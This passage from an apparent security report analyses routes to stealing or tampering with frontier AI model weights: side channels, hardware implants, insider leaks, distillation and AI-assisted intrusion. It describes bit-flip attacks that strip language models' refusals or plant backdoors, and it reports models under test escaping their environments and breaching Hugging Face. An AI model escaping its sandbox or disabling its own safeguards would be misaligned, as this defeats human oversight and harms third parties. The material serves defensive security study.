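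Many people who aren't technicians also enter these buildings. RAND warns that an attacker could use any service with access to the right room, including cleaning. Thieves posing as overnight janitors at Sumitomo Mitsui's London bank installed devices that recorded keystrokes, in an attempt to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. Robbers at a Chicago data facility incapacitated the guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment, in the fourth break-in there in two years. Taking servers would be a poor way to steal a model, because accelerator memory loses its contents without power and the disks may be encrypted.

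Suppliers handle the hardware before the developer does. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, components made in China are especially risky, though products from elsewhere may be vulnerable too. Guo and Tomlinson write that the rush for AI hardware has created a concentrated and poorly secured supply chain. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn that a backdoor added to a chip during manufacturing can bypass every other security mechanism, in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI labs against the most capable states.

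An attacker who tampers with hardware before delivery doesn't have to enter the data center, because the developer's own staff bring the device inside. The device still has to end up in a machine that runs the model, and the attacker then has to get terabytes of weights out unnoticed. The recordings for a side-channel attack would be even larger. An implant that copies data straight from a link would produce far less data and capture the weights exactly, so someone who can plant hardware in a server has little reason to measure its power draw instead.

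### What spies have taken before

Governments use the word TEMPEST, originally a US code name, for spying through equipment emissions and for protection against it. *Background on TEMPEST* (Jaikaran and Benson, 2026), a US Congressional Research Service memo, traces the discovery that emissions can reveal messages to Bell Labs, which made encryption equipment for the US Army and Navy during World War II. While testing a teletypewriter, engineers noticed that a distant oscilloscope reacted to it. One found he could read the unencrypted message from the oscilloscope's display.

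Interest faded after the war and returned in the 1960s, when US officers found microphones and antennas in or near sensitive government buildings. American spies were doing the same. RAND describes how the CIA studied the emissions of an Egyptian cipher machine, then picked them up with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. The cost has since fallen sharply. In one experiment that RAND cites, researchers used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room.

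The secrets in these cases were small. A teletypewriter of that era typed about 60 words a minute, or roughly 30 bits per second. An eavesdropper reading one continuously would need over 8,000 years to collect 8 trillion bits.

None of RAND's historical examples involves taking terabytes through a side channel. Its cases of physical and supply-chain intrusion include Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought, which let them collect secret messages from dozens of countries over several decades. They also include Stuxnet, an operation to deliver software that targeted Iran's nuclear program. The attackers reportedly set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz site with a USB device.

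This record is only weak evidence that such a theft is impossible. Much about TEMPEST is still secret, and until recently no one had a reason to steal a file that couldn't be copied some other way. Jaikaran and Benson also say that little is known about how well laboratory demonstrations carry over to real spying. The record is better evidence about access, because states have spent years, and bought or founded companies, to put one device in the right place.

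### Who controls the building

A developer that runs its own site can choose who enters, keep strangers' programs off its machines and decide how much to spend on shielding. An outsider faces every obstacle above and a real chance of getting caught.

A developer that rents hardware from a cloud company must also trust the company's technicians and administrators, and possibly its other customers. The developer can avoid sharing accelerators with those customers but has less control over who uses the next rack. Another customer may have a legitimate reason to keep equipment there, within a meter or two of the hardware running the model. The cloud company will normally try to stop a theft because it could lose business.

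An attacker can get much closer if the model runs on a customer's premises, because the customer controls physical security and may be the thief. The customer can build special cooling, lock the clock speed, switch off neighboring machines, run the same inputs thousands of times and practice on identical hardware. Most of the obstacles in the rack become engineering problems that the customer has unlimited time to solve. Recovering a whole frontier model from its emissions would still be doubtful, but memory and link taps become much more practical, as do attacks on the keys behind confidential computing, such as TEE.fail. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial accelerators, like makers of server processors, don't design against physical attacks. A developer that ships an encrypted model to a customer is therefore relying on hardware whose makers don't promise to protect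 the model from that customer.

A foreign government can get the same access to a data center on its territory, whether or not the operator agrees. RAND reports that on the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, soldiers broke into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. A secret order requiring the operator to give government specialists access would suit weight theft better, because a raid warns the developer, who can then withhold keys and shut down the model remotely. RAND cautions that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret. It says weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of such operations on their own soil.

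An attacker can buy an edge device, such as a robot or camera, and take it home. The published attacks on Jetson boards come closest to this situation. The attacker can take measurements for months and can ruin a few devices while learning how to open them. These are the best conditions for a side-channel attack, but a device with a few gigabytes of memory can't hold a model that needs terabytes. The attacker therefore gets a small model, although its developer may still consider it valuable.

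### Physical defenses and their cost

Jaikaran and Benson list four traditional defenses against spying on hardware emissions: distance, shielding, masking a signal among many others, and filtering. Cloud data centers get some protection as a side benefit of keeping outsiders at a distance and running many machines at once, but stronger protection takes deliberate work.

| Defense | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
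|---|---|---|
| Metal shielding | Radio signals leaving the rack or room | Probes and implants inside the shield, and leaks at openings |
| Power filters | Fast signals on power lines | Slow signals, in the kilohertz range |
| Device sweeps and X-rays | Hidden antennas, recorders and added components | Changes deep inside a chip, and machines nobody checked |
| Supervised access | A technician or cleaner working alone | Staff who cooperate with each other, or an owner who controls the guards |
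| Tamper detection | Opening protected hardware unnoticed | Changes made before the protection was in place |

A thin metal wall stops most radio signals. MIRI calculates that at BitJabber's frequency, 1 millimeter of steel is about 140 times the depth at which a signal starts to fade substantially. The weak points are the openings for air, coolant and cables. Some enclosures built to a US National Security Agency specification weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion, but MIRI expects that to be hard to match around an AI rack, which needs a lot of cooling and cabling.

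Protecting the weights may require far less than that. If a leaky enclosure weakened signals by only 40 decibels, a factor of 10,000, the *Kraken* result at one meter would take 20 billion traces instead of 2 million, by the same reasoning as for distance. Thiergart and colleagues list how strong rack shielding needs to be as an open question.

MIRI's design combines a sheet-metal enclosure with power filters, radio jammers and sensors to detect hidden transmitters. The parts would cost an estimated $35,000 to $150,000 for a group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. This rough estimate comes from a three-week study and assumes mass production. It leaves out guards and inspections, which could cost far more. Each inspection that takes apart ten racks to look for implants could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

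The design is also meant to stop an owner from secretly moving large amounts of data, not to keep out a spy, so it allows leaks of a few thousand bits per second. At 5,000 bits per second, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take over three years to leak, and one with a trillion would take about 50. An encryption key would take a twentieth of a second. The same enclosure should work better against an eavesdropper, who has no transmitter inside, but a developer can't rely on a limit of a few thousand bits per second to protect keys.

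Thiergart and colleagues would control access by requiring two authorized people to be present at all times, one of whom would escort every vendor. Entrances would have two sets of interlocking doors so that nobody could slip in behind someone else. They also want accelerators that detect tampering and can erase their secrets in response. Few of these measures are standard today. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a survey by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, finds that outside classified sites, current standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emissions.

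Inspectors can't take every machine apart, so they check a random sample. MIRI gives the chance of finding at least one altered device, where *p* is the share of devices with alterations, *n* is the number checked, and a check never misses anything:

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

Suppose a thief has tapped 64 of 10,000 accelerators, enough to copy a model split into 64 parts. Inspectors who check 300 accelerators have about an 85% chance of finding a tap. If the thief has tapped only one accelerator, to capture a key, the chance falls to 3%.

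## Are insiders, software flaws and distillation easier routes?

Some of a developer's employees can copy the model weights with one command, which is much easier than tapping 64 accelerators. Side channels are one of 38 ways to attack model weights on RAND's list. Fifteen of the others are ordinary computer break-ins, in which the attacker runs their own code on a machine, steals a login, or breaks or bypasses the access controls. Five more work through people, by means such as bribery, extortion and getting an accomplice hired, and three go through suppliers.

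The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on how feasible break-ins are, and they agreed that insiders are a significant risk. They rated only eight of the 38 attack methods as likely to be feasible for leading cyber powers (OC4 and OC5) but not for weaker attackers, which suggests that most of the methods don't require a state.

### Leaks of weights

The two best-known leaks of weights didn't involve a break-in. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a file-sharing download of the weights on a public forum. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, or about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each.

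In January 2024, a compressed version of a 70-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI appeared online. Mistral's chief executive said it was an old model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. It is one of two leaks RAND cites in saying that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time have leaked irreversibly.

In both cases the developer had given the files to outsiders. RAND's list covers this weakness under extra, less secure copies of sensitive data. Frontier labs also have many copies, including checkpoints saved during training, backups, compressed versions that need less computing power to run, and files on a cloud partner's servers. Someone stealing files can target the least protected copy, whereas a side-channel attack has to target hardware that is running the model.

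A lab can reduce the risk from insiders without slowing its staff down much. RAND notes that most people who use the weights don't need full read access to them, so the lab can require them to use an interface that runs the model but doesn't let them copy the weights. Bribing an employee then helps only if that person is one of the few who can bypass the interface.

No lab appears to have confirmed a theft of frontier weights in 2025 or 2026. This is only mildly reassuring, because neither a thief nor a victim has much reason to announce one.

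### Thefts of code and trade secrets

Most publicly known thefts from AI companies have involved documents and source code. The most prominent insider case involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. According to Axios' *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets for China* (2026), a jury found that Ding had taken more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network between May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account. The material described the hardware and software that Google's data centers use to train large models. Prosecutors said it included chip blueprints, but they didn't accuse him of taking model weights.

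The jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade secret counts stood. Each carried up to ten years in prison, but Ding received one year minus a day, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The State Department has since sanctioned Ding's business network, and he is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

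The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding still kept copying for about a year at Google, a company with one of the largest security budgets in the industry.

His case is weaker evidence about weight theft than it seems, because documents are much smaller than model weights. At 3 kilobytes of text per page, 2,000 pages come to about 6 megabytes. A 2-terabyte model is over 300,000 times as large, and copying one to a personal account would be much easier to notice.

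Unlike model weights, trade secrets can be stolen without copying a file. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a training method can leak through a conversation or a visible screen, and the experts they consulted rated human routes to such secrets as highly feasible for every category of attacker, including amateurs. These secrets are valuable because algorithms improve quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival who learns eight months' worth of a lab's ideas could train an equally good model with roughly half the computation.

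Mistral was the victim again in May 2026, this time through a supplier. A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted malicious code in TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* says the group then offered about 450 of Mistral's code repositories for around $25,000. The repositories contained roughly 5 gigabytes of source code for training, testing and delivering models.

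The two sides' accounts differ on how far the intruders got. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) says the investigation found that a developer's device was involved and that Mistral's global infrastructure was unaffected. But according to ForkLog, Mistral also confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer that the attackers had compromised its code-management system. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) lists training data among the stolen material, but an AI wrote that summary and may have misread "code for training." Even if all 5 gigabytes had been weights compressed to half a byte each, they would have held only 10 billion weights, far too few for a frontier model.

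When Mistral code went on sale again in September, the company denied a second breach. Amir (2026) noted in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the files looked a lot like those from May.

### Distillation

A rival can also imitate a model without stealing anything from the lab's computers. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The developer sends the teacher a large number of prompts, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones, for example by testing whether the code in them runs. The student then learns to predict the remaining answers token by token. Training reduces this quantity for each answer:

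*loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)*

Here *p₁* is the probability the student gave to the first token of the teacher's answer, *p₂* the probability it gave to the second, and so on. The loss is zero only if every one of these probabilities is 1.

US agencies say that Chinese companies use distillation on a huge scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens over millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, beginning by late 2024. Anthropic had already accused three of the six in February 2026, attributing more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

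According to the advisory, the companies got around regional restrictions by using resellers known as transfer stations. They also went through cloud providers and services that combine many models and hide the customer's identity. When a lab blocked one route, they switched automatically to another. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

Collecting outputs for distillation costs far less than training a model from scratch. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $250,000, about 0.3% of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. They would take up about 40 gigabytes, or 2% of the size of a 2-terabyte model.

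A student trained on that much text can pick up the teacher's way of solving problems, writing code or using tools. It doesn't get the teacher's weights, and it learns little about subjects that the prompts didn't cover. It may also miss much of the reasoning behind the answers, since labs often show customers only a summary of it. The advisory lists extracting this reasoning among the more advanced tactics. The student also has to be a capable model already. Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the advisory says, but Moonshot still had to build and train a model with trillions of parameters.

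For that reason, the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, rather than a supplement, needs more evidence. Some details in the advisory are also doubtful. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but neither model was publicly available by then. The advisory's list of models for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download. The overall account is still credible, particularly because Anthropic reported similar activity from its own records.

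Distillation makes every kind of weight theft less worthwhile, because it gives a rival part of the benefit for the price of some subscriptions. It is least useful to someone who wants the whole model, including abilities that the lab doesn't offer to customers. The agencies advise labs to watch for suspicious usage, share information with each other, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful, but none of these measures would hinder someone who had the weights.

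### Getting two terabytes out

Anyone who steals weights over a network has to send them somewhere. For a model that takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, a fast connection makes this trivial:

*16 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,600 seconds ≈ 27 minutes*

The lab can make the weights take longer to copy out by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. It enforces the limit on separate network equipment so that an attacker who takes over a server can't switch the limit off.

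| Limit on outbound data | Time to send 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 19 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 6 months |
| 100 kilobits per second | 5 years |

A strict limit on outbound bandwidth is practical for a language model because its normal output is small. A token is about 4 bytes of text, so a cluster that generates 100,000 tokens per second needs to send out only 3.2 megabits per second. At that limit, a thief would need 58 days to send 2 terabytes, and would use all the bandwidth needed to answer customers. A thief who tried to stay hidden by using only 1% of the bandwidth would need almost 16 years. The lab would have to set a higher limit to allow for images, video and network overhead. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outbound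 bandwidth from the systems that hold its weights.

A limit on outbound data has to cover every route by which data can leave. Research clusters are harder to restrict than customer-facing ones, because engineers move whole checkpoints between sites. A thief can also compress the weights before sending them. Going from two bytes per weight to half a byte cuts the transfer time by three quarters.

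Attackers also benefit from patience, because most intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years, according to RAND. A limit that stretches the theft to 19 days therefore helps only if somebody notices in that time. If the limit stretches the theft to several years, it is useful even if nobody notices, because the model will be out of date by the time the thief has it.

An insider can avoid the network altogether by copying the weights to a portable drive. A drive the size of a matchbox can hold two terabytes, and copying that much at 1 gigabyte per second takes 33 minutes. Labs therefore have to control the ports on their servers as well as network traffic.

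### Do side channels gain value as other routes close?

The best argument for side channels is that they avoid limits on outbound data, because a physical measurement doesn't cross the monitored network. The attacker doesn't need an account, leaves no login records, and can take the recordings away at any speed. If a lab fixes its software quickly, keeps the weights behind narrow interfaces, limits outbound traffic and requires two people to approve every copy, all the digital routes become harder, but the chips leak as much as before. A state that badly wants the model might then turn to methods that look absurd today.

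This argument has some merit, but it is much stronger for keys than for weights. Making other routes harder changes which attack is easiest, but it can't make an unworkable attack succeed. Nobody has come close to recovering a large model's weights from its emissions. Someone would also have to carry the recordings past the guards. Without compression, those from a single probe position could fill about 100 large hard drives, whereas the weights would fit on one.

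A tap on a chip link avoids the monitored network as well as a side channel does, and it is a better way to copy weights. If the lab encrypts the link, the attacker still has to find a key.

The argument for hardware side channels is most convincing when the target is an encryption key. Suppose a thief gets hold of an encrypted backup, perhaps on a disk that a contractor was supposed to destroy. The lab may guard it less carefully than a running server because it considers the contents unreadable. If the thief can then extract the key with a memory interposer or a similar device, they can decrypt the model without the key or the weights crossing the monitored network, so limits on outbound data would not stop the theft.

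Even then, the thief has to compare the attack with recruiting someone who administers the keys. A lab can patch a software flaw, but it can't eliminate the risk from insiders, because it will always need people to run its systems. If every sensitive action requires two people, the thief must corrupt or deceive both. That is harder, but intelligence services have much more experience recruiting people than measuring side-channel signals from accelerators.

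The shift toward side channels therefore probably matters only for the strongest attackers (OC5) and the best-defended labs. The thefts of 2026 don't suggest that labs are that well defended yet. TeamPCP got Mistral's code through a free software package and offered it for sale at about the price of a single data center accelerator.

### AI that finds software flaws

AI is making software break-ins easier. In June 2026, three researchers at Hacktron AI, a security startup, used Anthropic's Claude to get into OpenAI's private code on GitHub, a site where companies store software. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes the attack as security testing, and *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) explains how it worked.

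The researchers started with OpenAI's public user forum, which ran on a program called Discourse. Discourse processed uploaded images with a free tool, libheif. Because of a flaw in libheif, a specially made image could overwrite parts of the program's memory and make the server run the attacker's code. The developers of libheif had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but Discourse hadn't adopted the fix.

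On June 23, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to write an attack that worked on their own copy of Discourse. The attack failed on OpenAI's forum, where a safeguard placed the program's data at random locations in memory. The next day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which quickly found a way around the safeguard.

Inside the forum, the researchers found a mistake in the login system, which OpenAI's employees also used for sensitive internal systems. They took over one employee's account and reached the company's GitHub repositories. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that these contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets." No weights were reported among the files. OpenAI released a fix within 14 hours of hearing from the researchers.

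If an intruder had been able to read the weights for those 14 hours, they could have sent out 63 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, enough for 31 copies of a 2-terabyte model. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, they would have gotten about 3% of one copy.

The attack required three specialists, a flaw that was already public and a separate mistake in the login system, so it doesn't show that anyone with a chatbot can steal from an AI lab. But a safeguard that stopped the attackers when they used one Claude model on Tuesday no longer stopped the same attackers when they used another on Wednesday.

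In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environments and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and a monitoring tool had raised an alert as early as June 27. A lab that runs such agents on its own machines faces a new kind of insider threat. An agent might find a path to the weights that no employee knew about, and the lab might overlook the resulting alert.

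AI could help side-channel attackers too, by taking over much of the skilled work of disassembling GPU code, lining up traces and searching for better leakage models. But it can't shorten ten days of recording or get a probe past a guard, so for now it helps software attackers more.

Software attacks could become harder over time, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers do. Labs can update software in hours, as OpenAI did, but a flaw in a chip, such as the weakness in Intel's memory encryption, may last as long as the chip. If AI eventually makes software much more secure, hardware attacks will become more attractive by comparison, especially those that steal keys. Attackers could still use bribery and distillation, which don't depend on software flaws.

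The ratings for skill and detection in this table are rough judgments.

| Route | Access needed | Skill | Time | Amount obtained | Risk of detection | Known real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider copies files | Permission to read the weights | Low | Under an hour, or weeks to years with outbound limits | All the weights | High if the lab monitors copying | Ding at Google (documents, no weights) |
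| Outsider leaks a copy they were given | A copy from the developer | Low | Hours | All the weights, sometimes compressed | High once the copy is public | LLaMA in 2023, Mistral in 2024 |
| Stolen login or software flaw | An internet connection | Moderate to high, but falling with AI | Days to months, plus the transfer | Whatever the account can read | Moderate | OpenAI's code in 2026, in a security test |
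| Compromised supplier | A product the lab uses | Moderate to high | Hours to years, plus the transfer | Whatever the infected machine can read | Moderate | Mistral's code in 2026 |
| Distillation | Paid accounts | Moderate, plus the ability to train a model | Weeks to months | An imitation of some abilities, no weights | High, but blocking one account stops little | Six Chinese companies, according to US agencies |
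| Tap on a chip link | The inside of a server | High | One model loading per tap | An exact share of the weights, if the link is unencrypted | High if inspectors open the server | None public |
| Hardware attack on a key | A device in the server, or an account on the same hardware | High | Minutes to days, plus getting the encrypted file | A key, which may unlock all the weights | Moderate | None public against an AI lab |
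| Side channel that reads weights | A probe at every chip that holds part of the model | Very high | Years, if it works at all | Under 10,000 weights in published GPU attacks | High | Laboratory only |

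## Do hardware attacks threaten a model's integrity more than its secrecy?

To steal a model with a trillion one-byte weights, a thief has to get most of 8 trillion bits out of the hardware, because a copy works only if nearly every weight is roughly right. Breaking the model may take only one changed bit, since a single wildly wrong weight can spoil every answer the model gives.

### What one bit can do

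Many models store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. In the half-precision version of this format, one bit gives the sign, five give the exponent and ten give the significant digits. Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PrisonBreak*, use the example of a weight of about −0.1094, or −1.75 × 2⁻⁴. The format adds 15 to every exponent to avoid negative numbers, so the chip stores −4 as 11, which is 01011 in binary. If the first of those five bits flips, the stored exponent becomes 11011, or 27, and the true exponent becomes 12:

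*before: −1.75 × 2⁻⁴ = −0.109375*

*after: −1.75 × 2¹² = −7,168*

The weight is now 65,536 times as large. When the chip adds up the products behind an output, this weight's product is far larger than all the others unless its input is close to zero. A flip in the significant digits does far less, changing the weight in the same example to about −0.117.

Half-precision weights between −2 and 2 all have a top exponent bit of zero, so flipping that bit can enlarge nearly any weight in a typical model in this way. Bfloat16, another common 16-bit format, has eight exponent bits, so the same flip multiplies a weight by about 3 × 10³⁸. Integer weights are safer because flipping the top bit of an 8-bit integer changes the weight by only about as much as the largest weight in its block.

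Flipping a single bit can sharply reduce a language model's accuracy, but the effect depends on the bit and the model. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, simulated flips in 8-bit weights, one at a time, using several methods to choose the bits. With the most damaging method, 62 of 64 flips cut the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, by at least half. On Google's smaller Gemma-2-2B, none of the 64 flips chosen by the same method cut accuracy by even a tenth.

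### Flipping weights on a real graphics card

*GPUHammer* describes a Rowhammer attack that caused this kind of damage in hardware. The researchers used an Nvidia RTX A6000 with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory and error correction switched off. They hammered four of its memory banks for about 30 hours each and found eight bits that flipped.

The attack assumes that the attacker and the victim take turns on the same card. The attacker's program takes over the memory around a weak bit, then frees the part that contains it. The victim's software reuses freed memory immediately, so it loads its weights there. The attacker still holds the neighboring rows and hammers them.

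The researchers tried four of the eight bits on five image classifiers with half-precision weights (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3). Two of the bits lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight, and either one could reduce a classifier's accuracy from 57–80% to about 0.1%, no better than guessing at random among the thousand labels. The other two fell among the significant digits and made almost no difference.

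These figures are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each on a different weight. But with one of the damaging bits, eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the accuracy on average. The researchers only needed to know how the numbers lined up in memory, and they didn't choose which weight to hit or use its value.

Error-correcting memory would have repaired all eight flips, because each was the only one in its block.

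### Changing what a language model will say

An attacker may prefer a model that still works but misbehaves. Coalson and colleagues looked for bit flips that would stop language models from refusing harmful requests. They calculated which weights most influenced whether the model complied, then tried flipping the exponent bits of those weights. They kept a flip if it made harmful answers more likely without hurting ordinary ones much, and searched again with that flip in place. For a 7-billion-weight model, finding 25 flips took about nine days on one GPU.

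They tested the method in simulation, where they could flip any bit, and then on an A6000 with error correction off.

| | Simulated flips | Flips induced on the A6000 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 10, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights | 5, with 7 to 13 billion weights |
| Physical bits available | All | 10 found, 2 used |
| Flips per model | 5 to 25 | 19 to 25 |
| Harmful requests answered | 80–98% | 69–91% |
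| Average loss of accuracy on ordinary tasks | 2.3 percentage points | 3.3 percentage points |

Before the attack, the ten models answered about 9% of the harmful requests on average.

On the real card, the researchers used two weak bits to get the effect of 25 by exploiting a feature that moves idle programs out of GPU memory. After each flip, they forced the victim's model into the host's memory, then made it return with a different weight on the weak bit. The earlier flips stayed in the model because the system moved the altered weights back instead of loading fresh ones.

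Bit flips can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. *ROBBIN* (2026) studies how to do this with Rowhammer while a network is running. It notes that weak bits differ from one device to the next, so an attacker can't count on finding the particular flips a backdoor needs. This matters less for an attacker who only wants to cause damage, because many different flips can cause it.

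Crude damage is easier to notice, though. In Wang, Larson and colleagues' simulations, some flips made Llama-2-7B answer multiple-choice questions with line breaks or blanks instead of one of the four options. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) say in *SilentStriker* that earlier attacks on language models were easy to discover because they produced unnatural output. They choose flips that make a model worse at its tasks while its answers still read naturally, which again takes a careful search of the weights.

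### Does keeping the weights secret protect them from tampering?

The search in *PrisonBreak* requires a copy of the model, which an attacker doesn't have if the weights are secret. Coalson and colleagues tested whether flips found on one model would work on another. Flips found on Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which its developers built from Llama 2, raised Llama2-7B's rate of answering harmful requests from 1% to 49%. But flips found on the older Vicuna-7B-v1.3, which has the same architecture but different pre-training, barely affected v1.5, which answered 19.5% of the requests with the flips and 18.2% without them.

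An attacker can practice on the open version of a model before attacking a service built on it, but has nothing comparable to practice on for a secret frontier model. Stealing the weights would provide a copy, so good protection against theft also protects a model from precise tampering. The attacker must also know where a particular weight sits in memory. On the A6000, Coalson and colleagues could reach only weights in the first or last 2 megabytes or so of each layer, and a frontier model is spread over many chips.

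*Invisible Hands* (2025) proposes a way to choose which bits to flip using only the model's architecture, without knowing its weights. Wang, Larson and colleagues tested 64 bits chosen this way, flipping them one at a time, and 59 of the flips cut Llama-2-7B's accuracy by less than a tenth. But the method is meant for flipping several bits at once, so this test understates what it can do.

Attackers can avoid the problem by leaving the weights alone and corrupting the program that runs the model. *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) targeted the host processor, which decides which compiled program to use and sends the work to the GPU. A bit flip in the code for one of these decisions makes the processor do the opposite of what it should. The software is public, so the researchers could find suitable bits without knowing anything about the model.

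They then induced the flips with Rowhammer on a desktop computer with ordinary DDR4 memory and no error correction. Some flips made all four language models they tested produce gibberish. Others left the answers unchanged but made them take 97 to 125 times as long. A monitoring system that checked only the answers would not have detected the slowdown. In a separate test with simulated flips, a defense that repaired altered weights had no effect on either attack.

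Page table attacks, described earlier, go further because they give the attacker's program access to all of a GPU's memory. In GPUBreach, Lin, Yan and colleagues used this access to change one instruction in Nvidia's standard library for multiplying matrices. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. The same access let the researchers copy a language model's weights. An attacker with this access could read the weights, work out which ones to change and write new values without relying on a lucky bit flip each time. Reading the weights is then hardly more difficult than altering them, and the main remaining difference is that a thief has to transfer terabytes of data out of the data center.

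### What error correction and reloading can do

Turning on error correction makes it much harder to change a weight unnoticed. In GPUThor, Lin, Qu and colleagues hammered four banks of an error-corrected A6000 and caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair. Only one error went undetected, though it was enough for a page table attack. Coalson and colleagues needed at least 19 flips on real hardware to remove a model's refusals, and getting all of them past error correction looks hopeless at GPUThor's rate of undetected errors.

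The detected errors are harmful too, because they crash the card about once an hour. Restarting a cloud server takes around 20 minutes, so Lin, Qu and colleagues estimate that an attacker could keep it out of service for about five and a half hours a day. The A100 and later data center GPUs can limit the crash to the affected program. Administrators can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the counter on the tested cards became unreliable after a few thousand errors.

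Reloading the model from a clean copy removes bit flips in the weights. A developer can also check the weights in memory against a known fingerprint. At an assumed speed of 5 terabytes per second, an accelerator could read 192 gigabytes in about 0.04 seconds, so frequent checks would take little time. The check has to run on software the attacker hasn't altered, and catching an attack like JITterFlip would require a similar check on the program code.

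Damage to a running model is therefore usually temporary, and it affects only the customers using that copy, while a theft of the weights can't be undone. A developer would probably rather risk a day of bad answers from one server than the theft of its weights, even if the bad answers were much more likely.

### Sabotaging a training run

Training is a more attractive target than a running model, because damage done then can end up in every copy. Accelerators that train a model together regularly combine their calculated changes to the weights, so a wrong number from one can spread to the others within a single step. A large error will usually make the model visibly worse at its training task, and the engineers can return to an earlier saved version. A small error may survive, but later training may correct it. An attacker who wants to give the finished model a particular hidden flaw would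 probably do better to tamper with the training data. No one appears to have published a hardware attack that planted a chosen behavior in a large language model during training.

Delaying the training run is easier. According to Guo and Tomlinson, one server's failure can stop a run that lasts for weeks. If thousands of accelerators have to wait for each other, an attacker who crashed one of them as often as Lin, Qu and colleagues crashed their A6000 could waste more than a fifth of the cluster's time. Engineers would soon replace a machine that failed every hour, so the attacker would have to spread the failures across several machines.

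Telling sabotage from an accidental hardware fault may be difficult. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. Many such chips pass the manufacturer's tests. Large operators already look for them by screening hardware and repeating calculations, which should also catch crude sabotage. But if they find an error, they may blame a faulty chip and never look for an attacker.

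### Altered chips and firmware

Reloading doesn't help if the attacker controls the hardware. Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a device, among the most significant for AI data centers. Firmware runs beneath the operating system with high privileges, so malicious firmware can evade ordinary security software and survive a complete reinstallation. An attacker who takes over a server's baseboard management controller can change how the server starts and install other firmware. Guo and Tomlinson also warn that states target servers and accelerators in the supply chain to steal intellectual property and enable sabotage.

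The same hardware implant can often both steal a model and sabotage it. Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, note that malicious circuits added to a chip can expose data, alter it or make a system unavailable. But theft requires the implant to send out far more data. Stealing a 2-terabyte model means sending 16 trillion bits past whatever limits the developer has set on outgoing traffic. A sabotage implant may need only a rule built in before delivery, such as giving slightly wrong results after a certain date. Limits on outgoing data don't stop this kind of sabotage, because the implant never has to send anything.

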